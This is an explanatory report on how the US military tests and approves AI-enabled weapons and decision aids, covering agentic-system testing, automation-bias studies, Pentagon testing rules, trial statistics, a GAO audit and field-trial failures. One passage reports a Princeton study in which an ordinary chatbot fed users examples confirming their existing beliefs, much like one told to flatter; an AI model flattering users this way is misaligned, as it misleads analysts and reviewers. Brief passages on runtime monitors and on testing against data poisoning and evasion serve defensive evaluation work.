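In *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) ask how much confidence current testing methods can justify. They reviewed 240 documented testing practices and identified eight assumptions that agents weaken. For instance, testers assume that they can describe a system's inputs in advance, but an agent looks for its own inputs. Testers also assume that the system in use is the one they tested, but an agent's memory can change its behaviour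 from week to week without any update. Several agents working together may also fail in ways that none of them would alone.

The paper concludes that agents mainly weaken the argument that links test evidence to claims about the system in use. Even if an agent passed every required test, the results might be a poor guide to what it would do in an operation.

The paper proposes ten kinds of narrower claim, which a hypothetical agent for investigating ships can illustrate. The first would limit the agent to a defined mission, such as identifying merchant cargo from certain databases. Another covers every step the agent takes as well as its final answer, so the agent would fail if it identified the cargo correctly after opening the wrong ship's manifest. A third concerns limits that software enforces while the agent runs. For example, the software could block any report whose statement about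 the cargo has no link to a source document. Three more cover noticing, diagnosing and correcting changes in behaviour, and the last four concern groups of agents.

Since some evidence can come only from actual use, Richard and colleagues see fielding as a decision that officials must keep renewing. Test evidence would have an expiry date, as target records should, and someone would be responsible for the remaining uncertainty.

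These proposals are based on the review, interviews with experts and five illustrative scenarios. They have not been tried with a working agent, and many depend on methods that are not yet mature. The paper also does not assess whether people can supervise agents effectively, because this would require experiments with people as well as software tests.

### Human review under time pressure

Human review stopped the operation against the Chinese ship, but only at the last moment. The reason officials looked again is not public. They found out about the chatbot only when they examined the report closely, which suggests that the report was not clearly labelled as AI-assisted. Automation bias may explain why the analyst accepted the chatbot's answer, but not why others believed the report if they thought it was an analyst's own work. With a clear label, they would at least have known to check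 for the kinds of error that chatbots make.

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn described an experiment in which 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, had to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. After their first answer, some received a suggestion that supposedly came from a human analyst or an AI system, and they could then change it. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Automation bias was strongest among those with a little knowledge, and it levelled off among those who knew most. The difficulty of the task, people's confidence in themselves and the supposed competence of the aid also mattered.

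The participants were members of the public, not soldiers, and the AI gave a simple identification instead of a fluent written argument. The experiment also compared people who already differed in their knowledge of AI, so it can't show the effect of training. But it gives armies a reason to check whether a short introductory course makes staff more careful or only more trusting of AI.

Defense One (2026) describes two newer studies that used chatbots. In the first, Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave of the Wharton business school ran three experiments in which 1,372 people answered reasoning questions where the first answer that comes to mind is usually wrong. Participants could consult a chatbot that the researchers had secretly set to be right on some questions and wrong on others. In the first experiment, accuracy was 25 percentage points higher than without a chatbot when the chatbot was right,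 and 15 points lower when it was wrong. Using the chatbot also made people more confident, even when their answers were wrong. The effect persisted under time pressure in the second experiment, and when participants received feedback and payment for correct answers in the third.

If those effects held for intelligence work, a chatbot would improve average accuracy as long as it was right more than 37.5% of the time (25 × 0.375 = 15 × 0.625), which helps explain why such tools are attractive. But average accuracy gives every error the same weight. If spoiling an answer does ten times as much harm as improving one does good, the chatbot has to be right about 86% of the time to do as much good as harm. For a report that could lead troops to board a Chinese ship, the ratio could be far higher than ten.

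The second study, from Princeton, was about chatbots that agree too readily. The researchers asked 557 people to find a hidden rule about numbers. An ordinary chatbot tended to give examples that fitted what the person already believed, and it hindered discovery about as much as one instructed to flatter. People who were given unbiased examples found the rule about five times as often. An analyst who already suspects a nuclear cargo could get the same kind of false support, and so could a reviewer who asks the same chatbot whether the analyst is right.

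Neither study used military staff or classified intelligence, so the effects may be larger or smaller in a headquarters. The studies still give little reason to expect a hurried reviewer to catch a plausible error just by reading the report. Time pressure may also be growing. Intelligence officials told CNN that AI is pushing analysts to produce and share reports faster. According to The Daily Beast, one of CNN's sources said there is no real guidance on how a human in the loop will prevent civilian casualties or attacks on friendly forces.

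A reviewer with little time can at least choose which statements to check. If tracing one statement takes six minutes, a report with 20 statements takes two hours, and a reviewer with 20 minutes can trace only three. In the ship case, those three should have been the ship's identity, the description of the cargo and the evidence that the cargo was for a nuclear weapon. Reading the manifest before the chatbot's conclusion would also help the reviewer form an independent opinion.

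Commands can measure how well their reviewers catch errors by planting known errors in reports during an exercise, giving reviewers as much time as they would have in a real operation, and counting how many errors get through. If reviewers caught 80% of the errors in two hours but only 30% in 20 minutes, commanders could use those results to decide how long to hold a report before anyone acts on it.

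## What the United States requires before an AI weapon is fielded

Officials can withdraw a doubtful intelligence report at the last moment, as they did with the one on the Chinese ship. They may not have that chance with a weapon that chooses its own targets, so American rules require most of the checks before the weapon is fielded.

Suppose an army installs the vehicle model from the earlier examples on an attack drone, which searches an area for missile launchers and can strike one without an operator's approval. The programme would consult the Pentagon's guidebooks, which are only advisory, during developmental testing and follow Manual 5000.101 in operational testing. Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapons, requires senior officials to approve such a weapon before formal development and again before fielding. The manual and the directive bind the Pentagon's organisations, but its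 leaders can waive or rewrite them. A few duties come from statute, which only Congress can change.

### Developmental testing

The Department of Defense issued two guidebooks on developmental testing in 2025, one for AI-enabled systems and one for autonomous systems. It wrote the AI guidebook for government test teams and expects to revise it as methods improve. Programme managers are not required to follow the AI guidebook.

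The guidebook starts from the problem that nobody can test an AI system comprehensively. If ten conditions, such as height, season and cloud cover, can each take five values, there are almost 9.8 million combinations. Testers can try only a small share of these, and a learned model may fail in conditions that fall between the ones they tried. Developers may also have changed the system by the time the results arrive.

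Much of the advice is therefore to involve testers early, while developers can still change the requirements. For example, developers could replace the untestable "The drone shall recognise launchers reliably" with "The drone shall find 90% of uncovered launchers by day from 1,000 metres". The guidebook also advises testers to ask whether a practical test programme could produce the evidence. No army could fly enough trials to check a limit of one wrong attack in a million flights, even though the limit is clear.

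Formal methods, which use mathematical proof instead of trials, can provide some of the evidence that trials cannot. Engineers may be able to prove that the drone's software never releases a weapon outside a chosen area, provided the position data are right. They cannot prove that the drone will always recognise a launcher, because nobody can define one precisely enough. Engineers can also add runtime assurance, in which a simpler program monitors the learned model during flight and switches to a safe action, such as returning to base, if the model exceeds set limits.

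The evidence from this stage includes the quality of the datasets, the model's scores, its known weaknesses and early findings about how operators use it. The size of the programme determines who judges this evidence. The Under Secretary for Research and Engineering approves the developmental test strategy for the largest programmes the office oversees. For the other programmes it oversees, the Under Secretary only advises the milestone decision authority, the official who decides whether a programme may move to its next stage.

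The guidebook does not yet cover generative AI properly, and its treatment of reinforcement learning is incomplete. In reinforcement learning, a model learns by trial and error to make a series of choices, so developers might well use it to teach the drone to search an area or dodge air defences.

### Operational testing under Manual 5000.101

*DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) sets the Department of Defense's rules for operational testing of AI-enabled systems. It took effect on 9 December 2024 and covers systems bought through any of the Pentagon's standard routes, including secret programmes. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation must approve any exception for a system on that office's oversight list.

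The manual divides the data into four sets. Developers train the model on one and tune it on another. They share a third with the testers, so that both sides measure the finished model in the same way. The government withholds the fourth, the independent test set, and is supposed to enlarge it over time. The programme manager and the testers jointly appoint a "trusted agent", who helps to maintain the test data.

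The United States requires the model to be tested inside the complete weapon, but testing it on its own is optional. This makes sense because developers may have to compress the model to fit the drone's processor, which can change its outputs. The drone may also use one model to find vehicles, another to classify them and a third to steer, and a small error in the first could cause errors in the others.

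Testers have to establish whether the weapon does its job, whether troops can operate and maintain it, whether it survives attack and, where relevant, how lethal it is. Their tests must include attacks on the AI itself, such as data poisoning and evasion. The manual suggests finding faults with fuzz testing, which feeds the system random and unexpected inputs, and differential testing, in which testers compare the outputs of similar programs and investigate any disagreement. It also suggests combinatorial testing, which systematically covers the interactions between conditions. In the example with ten conditions, a few dozen well-chosen trials can include every pair of values, such as snow with a low sun, but they may miss a fault that appears only when three conditions occur together.

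The test plan must also describe how the programme will monitor the weapon after fielding and which measurements testers will repeat when its sensors, data or opponents change. Testers are to help write the contracts so that they get access to the training data, the trained model and the training settings. Without it, they could not check whether supposedly new test images had been in the training set.

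Each service has an operational test agency that plans and runs the trials. For programmes on the oversight list, the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation reviews the plans and reports separately on the results. By law, a major weapons programme cannot go beyond low-rate production until it has completed initial operational testing and the Director has reported to Congress. The Director cannot veto a weapon, so the milestone decision authority, the official who decides whether a programme proceeds, can still approve buying it after a bad report. The law's limit on production may also not apply to a cheap drone, because its programme may cost too little to count as major.

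The manual sets no pass mark or minimum number of trials. Testers have to define for themselves what is adequate, for instance by measuring how much the test images differ from the training images and how well the test images cover the conditions expected in use.

### How many trials are enough

Statistics gives a lower limit for the simplest case, in which each trial of the drone either succeeds or fails and the chance of success is the same every time. If that chance, called the reliability, is *R*, the probability that the drone succeeds in all of *n* independent trials is *Rⁿ*.

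A drone with a reliability of 90% would get through 29 trials without a failure only 4.7% of the time, since 0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.047. A less reliable drone would do so even less often. Testers who see 29 successes in a row can therefore say with 95% confidence that reliability is at least 90%. After 28 successes the figure would be 5.2%, just too high. For any reliability *R* and confidence *C*, the number of trials without a failure has to be at least

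*n* = ln(1 − *C*) / ln *R*,

rounded up to a whole number. If testers allow one failure, they need more than half as many trials again:

| Reliability to be shown, at 95% confidence | Trials with no failures | Trials with one failure allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 46 |
| 95% | 59 | 93 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | 4,742 |

The 95% means that, at least 95% of the time, the method would reject a drone that falls short. It is not the probability that this particular drone is good enough, which also depends on what testers knew beforehand. The method can also reject good weapons. A drone with a true reliability of 95% would get through 29 trials without a failure only about 23% of the time. Even with a drone that is 99% reliable, about a quarter of such tests would include at least one failure, so a developer who wants to be fairly sure of passing has to build a drone much more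 reliable than the requirement.

Testers usually need more trials to check a system's false-alarm rate than to check how often it misses targets. In the earlier example, where one vehicle in 100 was a launcher, the model's false-alarm rate had to be about 0.9% for half of its alarms to be correct. To show with 95% confidence that the rate was no higher than that, testers would have to show the drone about 330 vehicles that were not launchers, without a single false alarm. To show with the same confidence that its recall was at least 90%, they would need only 29 launchers, if the drone found them all.

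Live trials soon become impossible when errors are very rare. In 2003, US Patriot missile systems mistakenly shot down about one aircraft per 20,000 coalition sorties. To support a claim that the error rate is below that level, testers would need about 60,000 real or simulated sorties without a mistake. Simulation can supply that many, but the result depends on how closely the simulation matches the real weapon and its surroundings, so Manual 5000.101 requires testers to validate their simulations.

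The formula also assumes that the trials are independent. Suppose testers score 300 images from ten flights, with 30 images from each. Images from the same flight share the same light, terrain and vehicles, so the drone will tend to get them all right or all wrong. Statisticians estimate the effective number of trials as

*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*),

where *m* is the number of images per flight and *ρ* measures how strongly results within a flight go together, from 0 to 1. If *ρ* is 0.5, the 300 images are worth about 19 independent trials, too few to support even 90%.

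The trials also don't support any claim about conditions that testers left out. Suppose the drone succeeds in all 29 trials in clear weather, but 30% of its missions will be in snow. The trials support a claim of 90% reliability in clear weather, but no claim about snow. If the drone always fails in snow, its overall reliability could be as low as 0.7 × 90% = 63%. To support 90% separately for each of 36 combinations of angle, weather and terrain, testers would need 36 × 29 = 1,044 successful trials. They could run fewer only if they had reason to expect performance to change smoothly between conditions. An enemy who learns how the drone works will also try to create conditions that the testers missed.

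Retraining weakens the evidence too, because the 29 successes came from the old model. Testers can still use the old results to decide what to test, but they can't simply add them to the new ones. If developers retrained the drone every month and testers repeated the 299-trial test each time, the testers would have to run 3,588 trials a year.

Testing many versions also makes it more likely that one will pass by luck. If 20 versions each had a true reliability of only 90%, there would be about a 62% chance that at least one would complete 29 new trials without a failure. That version would be no more reliable than the other 19, despite its clean test record. Testers should therefore count the versions that failed and test the chosen one again on new cases.

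### The senior review under Directive 3000.09

The Department of Defense issued Directive 3000.09 in 2012 and published the latest known version in January 2023, describing the changes as a clarification rather than a major revision. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. It does not prohibit such weapons, but it requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not specify what is appropriate in each case.

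Every autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon must go through verification and validation. Verification checks whether the developers built what the specification describes, and validation checks whether the result suits its intended use. Realistic developmental and operational tests must show that the weapon works as expected against an enemy who adapts. The weapon must also stay within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must break off the attack or request instructions from an operator. The standard of evidence should rise with the harm a failure could cause, but the directive gives no figures, so the officials who review the weapon decide whether 29 trials or 299 are enough.

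Before formal development, the attack drone would need approval from the Under Secretary for Policy, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. They would examine the design, its safeguards, the test plans and a preliminary legal review. Before fielding, the drone would need a second approval, with the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment replacing the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering. By then, the reviewers should have test results and a full legal review, and operator training and a doctrine for using the weapon should be in place.

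A working group prepares the papers for the senior reviewers. Michael Horowitz, whose experiment on automation bias came up earlier, was the Pentagon official responsible for this policy in 2023. He told Breaking Defense that the group would collect the information but the senior reviewers would make the decision. This makes named people at the top of the Pentagon responsible, but they depend on their subordinates' summaries, and an omission in a summary could mislead all three reviewers.

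Many weapons don't need this review. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) lists several exemptions for operator-supervised systems that attack objects, not people. One covers defending bases against sudden or massed attacks, and another covers protecting drones on operations. Patriot's automatic mode would probably fall under the first, although the mistakes of 2003 happened in that kind of defence. Exempt weapons still have to meet the directive's testing requirements.

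Semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets that an operator has selected, are also exempt from the senior review. The army could therefore avoid the review by having an operator approve each of the drone's targets. This may be a real safeguard if the operator has time and an independent view of the target. But if the operator has five seconds and sees only the label the drone has given the target, the weapon may differ little in practice from the one that needed three senior officials' approval.

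The directive also requires retesting after changes. Programmers must run regression tests to check that safety features still work, and identify any new operating states, such as searching, tracking or attacking, and any new transitions between them. Testers must examine each new or altered state. This suits hand-written control software, but retraining a drone's AI can change which vehicles it attacks without adding any state, so testers can't rely on a list of states to decide which tests to repeat. An approved weapon needs a new senior review if a change makes it substantially different, for example in its targets or algorithms.

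In cases of urgent military need, the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review, but not the legal one. According to AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, the act contains a section on notification of such waivers and extends earlier reporting rules to cover legal reviews. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) notes that the Pentagon has said little about how it applies the directive or which weapons have gone through the review. Without the number of weapons reviewed, rejected or sent back for changes, outsiders can't judge how demanding the process is.

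### The update due in September 2026

On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December, though it may have one it has not released. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports that the Pentagon approved its revised targeting doctrine in April without announcing it, and that the newest public edition of that doctrine dates from 2018. The 2023 text is the latest version of the directive that outsiders can check, so they can only guess what the update changes.

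The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) contains the order and requires a review of the directive every year, which could help the rules keep up with the technology. The new text must respect the chain of command and fit the memorandum's wider policy, which calls for both rigorous testing and the removal of "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" but does not specify which existing reviews count as barriers.

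The memorandum defines robustness as maintaining a level of performance in varied circumstances, "including outside intended operating conditions". If the update adopted this definition as a requirement, testers would also need evidence from outside those conditions. They could hardly expect full performance there, but they could check that the drone detects that it is outside its intended conditions and stops attacking.

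The memorandum also ordered standard testing methods, which were due by 3 October. Officials are to publish them only "where appropriate", so they may stay secret too.

In a letter to the Pentagon, Senator Gallego (2026) doubted that the 90-day deadline allowed enough analysis. He asked how the new directive would prevent autonomous weapons, and software that recommends targets, from causing attacks on US troops. He also pointed out that an accident could lead a host country to restrict American bases or flights, which would give an enemy a reason to cause such an accident by manipulating a hastily fielded system. Even a failure that hurts nobody could therefore lose the United States the use of an airfield, a risk that ordinary reliability figures don't measure.

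The Pentagon's definition of "autonomous weapons" determines whether a weapon needs the senior review. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) argues that people can't agree on what the term means, and that the Pentagon should make its definitions clearer by updating them instead of replacing them.

The order also came during a wider dispute about limits on military AI. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that the Pentagon had already told suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models, which implied that it would reconsider its earlier restraints. According to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, the once obscure directive is now central to an argument over whether the government has adequate safeguards for using AI in bombing.

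### A smaller office for operational testing

In May 2025, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation to shrink from 94 people to 46, made up of 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader. He said that an internal review had found redundant and non-essential work that no law required, and that this work slowed the delivery of weapons to troops. The Pentagon expected to save more than $300 million a year. The salaries of 48 people can't account for that much, so most of the saving must come from elsewhere, such as contractors.

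Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee, called the decision reckless. He warned that the office might no longer be able to oversee critical programmes properly, and that troops could receive faulty weapons as a result.

The staff cut does not abolish operational testing, because the services' own agencies run most of the trials and the law still requires the Director's reports. The office is valuable because it provides a second look by people who don't answer to the service that wants the weapon. They can ask why a plan has no trials in snow, or whether 300 images came from only ten flights. If the number of programmes stays the same, each remaining staff member has about twice as many to follow. AI makes this work harder, since Manual 5000.101 calls for specialists in learning models and data, and for testing that continues after fielding. There is no public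 count of trials the office has dropped or problems it has missed since the cut, so the effect on weapons is still unknown.

Responsibility for testing may shift again. On 30 September 2026, Hegseth created Project Agincourt, which is to prepare a new command for autonomous warfare. According to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*, a small Pentagon office for uncrewed systems is expected to handle developmental testing, and a joint task force to handle operational testing, training and deployment. A Senate bill would set up a similar command with its own operational test authority. Putting testers close to users could help them find practical faults quickly, but a commander under orders to deploy drones would also be in charge of the tests that could show they aren't ready.

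### GAO's audit of October 2026

On 14 October 2026, GAO published *Artificial Intelligence*, an audit of how the Pentagon follows its principles for "responsible AI". *Artificial Intelligence* traces these to ethical principles adopted in 2020 and a 2021 memorandum that set out six tenets on matters such as oversight, requirements and testing. A 2022 plan turned the tenets into 64 lines of effort. The Chief Digital and AI Officer gives guidance, and the services and agencies carry it out.

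The tenets have less force than the manual or the directive. Alissa Czyz, who directed the audit, told KJZZ in *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) that the tenets come from a memo, not a department instruction, although the Pentagon has signalled that it wants people to follow them. Some of the same ideas are still binding on programmes, because Manual 5000.101 requires a weapon's test plan to show how the weapon meets the ethical principles and how its users will monitor it.

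GAO surveyed officials from ten projects, which included target recognition, surveillance and tools for tactical decisions. Most said they had taken at least initial steps to follow the tenets. But six said their teams had identified risks in using their system in operations, and four said their system's requirements were not aligned with the tenets. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment.

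The six teams that identified a risk may have been more thorough than the other four, because identifying risks is part of good testing. "Don't know" is also different from "no", and some of the projects were at an early stage. Still, monitoring depends on records that designers have to plan for, so someone on each project should be able to answer the question fairly early. The published answers don't show whether the manual's requirement for a monitoring plan doesn't cover those three projects, whether they hadn't reached that point, or whether they were ignoring it.

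The survey of ten projects also cannot show how common such problems are. The Pentagon had reported 378 uses of AI by February 2026, so the survey covered less than 3% of them, and GAO did not select the projects at random. Even in a random sample, if three projects out of ten gave a particular answer, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. The survey could also have missed serious faults. If one project in ten had a particular fault, a random sample of ten would miss it about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰).

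A survey like this can establish that a problem exists. At least some officials working on military AI in 2026 could not say whether anyone would monitor their system, and some thought the system's requirements did not match the Pentagon's principles. That is enough reason to ask the same questions about the other 368 uses.

GAO's findings on the Pentagon's organisation are firmer because they rest on counts. Military Times reports that 29 of the 64 efforts were unfinished in April 2026, four years after the plan. The count gives small and large tasks equal weight, so it doesn't mean that 45% of the work remained. In February, the Responsible AI Division had filled only three of its ten authorised posts. Officials said they were unlikely to fill the others during a reorganisation that had moved the Chief Digital and AI Officer from under the deputy secretary to under the research chief.

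A working council meant to settle common problems did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials said other work had taken priority, including guidance on generative AI. Four organisations told GAO that closer cooperation could have eased difficulties they had during the gap. ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing* gives differing interpretations of guidance as an example of a problem the council should resolve. If two services read "continuous monitoring" differently, one might record every input and output while the other waits for complaints.

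GAO recommended that the Pentagon give the council a charter and act on the division's staffing. The Pentagon agreed to both but had done neither by 22 October, according to KJZZ. GAO also suggested that Congress order the Pentagon to act on older recommendations, including one to define who is responsible for what.

In January Hegseth said that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh "the impacts of imperfect alignment". GAO argues instead that responsible practices speed adoption, much as War on the Rocks argued about testing. GAO's audit does not measure this effect, and each view could be right in different cases. Delaying a drone for a few weeks of testing may not be worthwhile if troops need it to survive, but the same delay may be well worthwhile for software that draws up a target list.

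### Where a programme can slip between the rules

The rules leave room for error once a weapon's software, such as the attack drone's, starts to change. The Pentagon increasingly buys software through its Software Acquisition Pathway, whose rules call for a usable version within about a year of first funding and new releases at least once a year, though developers may release far more often. Manual 5000.101 still applies on this route, but the programme manager proposes the criteria that trigger new operational testing.

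Suppose the trigger is a fall in recall of five percentage points. The retrained model from the earlier example found more launchers but raised more false alarms, so it would not set off the trigger, even though the drone would attack more lorries. A better trigger would cover both missed launchers and false alarms, as well as any change in the training data, because a new model can fail in ways that don't show up in either average.

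A newer instruction on software has been in force since 8 September 2026. ExecutiveGov's *DOW CIO Issues Accelerated Mission Software Policy* says that it ties operational evaluation to the automated systems that build and release software, so that testing can keep pace with releases. According to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*, the instruction also requires developers to treat AI-written code as unverified, and a person must approve AI-generated changes to safety-critical functions. Teams must also record which models, versions and significant datasets they used to generate or test software.

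Those rules were written for AI that writes code, and they fit less well when the AI is part of the weapon. If Claude or another model rewrites the drone's weapon-release code, a person has to approve the change. If developers retrain the recogniser on 5,000 new images, the code might stay the same, yet the drone may now attack different vehicles. Reviewers need to treat the new images and the new model as a safety-critical change too. Since there is no altered code to read, they need to examine the data and repeat the trials.

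Decision aids can be subject to fewer rules than weapons. Directive 3000.09 covers weapons, so software that only proposes targets doesn't need its senior review, even if commanders approve hundreds of proposals a day. The software may still need operational testing, and the manual allows faulty inputs in the independent test set. Testers could add outdated records, such as one that lists a school as the base it used to be, and count how many reach the strike list. A test that used only accurate records would miss the kind of error that led to the Minab strike.

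A weapon that combines different kinds of AI is the most awkward case. Developers might, for example, add a language model that uses intelligence reports to select which part of the area the drone searches first. The manual has procedures for the recogniser, which learned from labelled images, but excludes generative AI until methods mature. It also tells testers to judge the combined results of all the models in a system. Testers could fly the whole drone and count its errors, but they would have to devise their own tests for cases where a mistaken report sends it over a village.

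## Field trials and faster approval in the United States, 2025 and 2026

When several software programs control one vehicle or weapon, some faults appear only when everything runs together outdoors. American trials exposed such faults in 2025 and 2026, first in uncrewed Navy boats and later in an Army division's equipment in the Mojave Desert. In those years, Pentagon leaders also shortened the approval process between a trial and use by troops.

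### Drone boats that stopped

In May 2025 the Navy tried to launch 30 uncrewed boats that relied on Lattice, autonomy software from the American company Anduril. The boats rejected their inputs and automatically idled, which made them a hazard to other vessels in the exercise. Military personnel worked overnight until 9 a.m. to tow them ashore. Shelby Holliday and colleagues reported this in The Wall Street Journal that November, and Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?* excerpts their article.

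It is unclear how many boats stopped. The excerpt reads as though all 30 did, but The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches*, which summarises the same article, puts the number at more than a dozen. Anduril's account, quoted at length in Chomsky's *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests*, mentions only several.

Anduril attributed the failure to a software fault and said it had fixed the fault before testing resumed. In a follow-up report, four sailors warned of "extreme risk to force and potential for loss of life" unless the software's configuration was immediately corrected and vetted. Their wording suggests that the settings may have been wrong rather than the code, but Anduril has not explained the fault in detail. Nothing in the accounts suggests that a learned model made a perception error.

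Idling may have been the intended response to a bad command, because a stopped boat is usually less dangerous than one speeding in the wrong direction, but another boat can still hit it. In July 2025, during another Navy test off California, a drone boat stalled, and while officials were trying to fix a software glitch, a second one struck its side and vaulted over its deck. Weeks earlier, a drone boat had suddenly accelerated and capsized the support boat towing it, throwing the captain into the water. TRT World's *US Navy's drone fleet project, aimed to counter China* carries Reuters' report of both accidents, which involved boats from the companies Saronic and BlackSea.

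A person with direct knowledge told Reuters that both accidents came from a combination of software failures and human error. Some of the problems involved communication between the boats' onboard systems and external autonomy software. Each program could pass its own tests and still process the other's messages incorrectly, so testers need to test them together, including when one stops responding. They also need to test what happens when a boat stops, such as whether the others detect and avoid it. In June 2026, GAO called on the Navy to improve how it develops autonomous systems (Ceder, 2026, *US Navy must improve process for developing autonomous systems, watchdog says*).

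### Anduril's reply

Anduril answered reports of its failed tests in an essay, admitting "we do fail … a lot". The company said that more than 200 engineers at six sites carry out thousands of tests a year, and that the published failures were a "tiny fraction" of these. Shannon Prior, a spokesperson, called test failures "natural – and intentional", according to Reuters. One of the company's examples was a software fault that made the launch tube of its Altius drone recoil dangerously. Engineers paused the demonstration and fixed the fault, and the drone flew two days later.

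The company is right that trials should expose failures, and a trial without any may have been too easy. But the number of tests doesn't show how often they succeeded. Prior said that Altius had flown more than 2,000 hours but not how the flights had gone, and Reuters could not find out how many had failed. If the thousands of tests include bench checks of single parts, a low failure rate is weak evidence of how 30 complete boats perform at sea.

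Anduril's reply also doesn't address the sailors' main complaint. The sailors wrote of continuous safety and operational security violations and said that the company's representatives had misguided the military. The Navy said that it had handled the exercise safely. A trial that usefully exposes a fault can still put people at unnecessary risk, for instance if a supplier has overstated how well its software works and the organisers have too few tow boats ready.

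### Ten days in the Mojave

Project Convergence is a series of large Army experiments with new equipment. The 2026 exercise, Capstone 6, took place at Fort Irwin, California, from 20 to 29 July. Nearly 10,000 people from the United States, Britain, Australia, Canada and New Zealand tried more than 90 technologies, concepts and formations, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *10,000 troops test drones, AI in Mojave exercise* (2026). They fought mock battles against an American regiment based at the fort that could choose its own tactics.

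The Army mainly wanted to test Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2), which combines data from scouts, artillery, aircraft and supply units and uses AI to help commanders plan. Major General Patrick Ellis, who commands the 4th Infantry Division, said the most successful part was the shared picture of where soldiers were and where they believed the enemy was (Axios' *Army turns "the dials up" on next-gen networking in California desert* (2026)). Military officials said sharing data cut the time to plan missions and brief troops by two-thirds, according to Sky News Arabia's *تدريبات في الصحراء تكشف نقاط ضعف الأسلحة الأميركية الحديثة*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal report.

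The evidence that AI sped up intelligence analysis is weaker. Minval, an Azerbaijani news site, summarises the same report and says that AI tools greatly accelerated intelligence analysis and target selection during the trials. Sky News Arabia mentions the improvement right after an episode from the war with Iran, as if the improvement had occurred in real operations. Neither summary gives figures for the increase in speed or for how many of the faster answers were right, and the Minab strike showed that speed is of little use when the underlying record is wrong.

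The failures are better documented. The temperature came close to 43°C by the Journal's account and at one point reached 50.5°C by The Telegraph's. Spider's Web's *Starlink przegrzał się na pustyni. Ratowali internet mokrą koszulką* (2026) describes its effect on terminals for Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service. DefenseScoop's *More reach, more to carry, more to learn* (2026) and DefenseScoop's *‘Ready, but not done’* (2026) draw on four days of reporting from the exercise. Most of the problems they found were not in software:

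| Problem | Likely kind of fault | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Servers overheated; batteries drained and would not recharge | Hardware | Minval |
| Starlink terminals sent and received less data | Hardware | Spider's Web |
| Anduril's Bolt-M attack drone overheated when it hovered | Hardware | DefenseScoop |
| Drones lost contact with their operators over ridges | Radio link and terrain | DefenseScoop |
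| Jamming disturbed the drones' video | Mock enemy's action | DefenseScoop |
| Some applications did not show all the data that soldiers needed | Software | DefenseScoop |
| A Rogue 1 drone had a 30-second lag | Disputed by its maker | DefenseScoop |

The Starlink network kept working, but antennas overheated. Electronics often slow down when hot to prevent damage, and soldiers restored some antennas by covering them with T-shirts soaked in iced water. Software can reduce or worsen the effects of a hardware fault, and Anduril said it was changing the Bolt-M's software and operating procedures as well as its cooling.

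Operators may have caused some of the faults themselves. The Army kept suppliers out of the training area so that soldiers would have to cope without them, and the maker of the Rogue 1 said it had very little time to train the soldiers. The Army Test and Evaluation Command therefore compared soldiers' complaints with digital records from the equipment. If a soldier reports that a map froze at 14:10, the records may show that the terminal overheated, that the link dropped behind a hill or that the application crashed while the link was working, and each of these needs a different repair.

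The exercise produced little public evidence about the AI. Soldiers identified targets by looking at the drones' video, although some drones could track a target automatically. Anduril said the Bolt-M was connected to NGC2, but none of the soldiers DefenseScoop interviewed said the drones they tested were connected to it. According to Minval, the drones were not fully autonomous and AI did not help their operators. Minval also reported that soldiers kept flights to half the maximum time or less to save batteries and avoid losing aircraft. Nobody has published an accuracy figure for any target recogniser at the exercise.

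### From the desert to more units

Army leaders declared the exercise a success on the day it ended and said they would soon supply parts of NGC2 to more units. Ellis called the system "functional but not optimized", according to Military Times (2026). In August the Test and Evaluation Command was still working on its results. By 21 September, III Armored Corps at Fort Hood, Texas, was receiving a basic version, Lawrence reported in *III Armored Corps receiving baseline NGC2 capabilities* (2026).

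Two divisions had been testing versions of NGC2 for about a year, so the decision rested on more than the ten days. In one earlier trial the 4th Infantry Division met 11 of its 13 critical objectives, and Ellis said that software for a planned firing exercise was not quite ready (The Washington Times (2025)). The Army also said it might leave out redundant applications and poor hardware. Joe Welch, who manages the programme, said it was easier to supply data and applications to higher headquarters than radios and small computers to troops at the front. This fits the evidence from the Mojave, where heat and terrain did the most harm to equipment in the field. Outsiders can't check whether the independent evaluators agreed that the rest of the system was ready.

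Project Convergence had already faced extreme heat at its 2020 exercise in Arizona, where temperatures reached 120°F (49°C) and aircraft tyres burst on the runway, according to Defense News' *At Project Convergence, the US Army experienced success and failure* (2020). The exercise's commander said that equipment that worked there would work almost anywhere. But the exercise tested only the equipment the Army had brought, and by 2026 the Army was buying commercial products that had to go through the same test for the first time.

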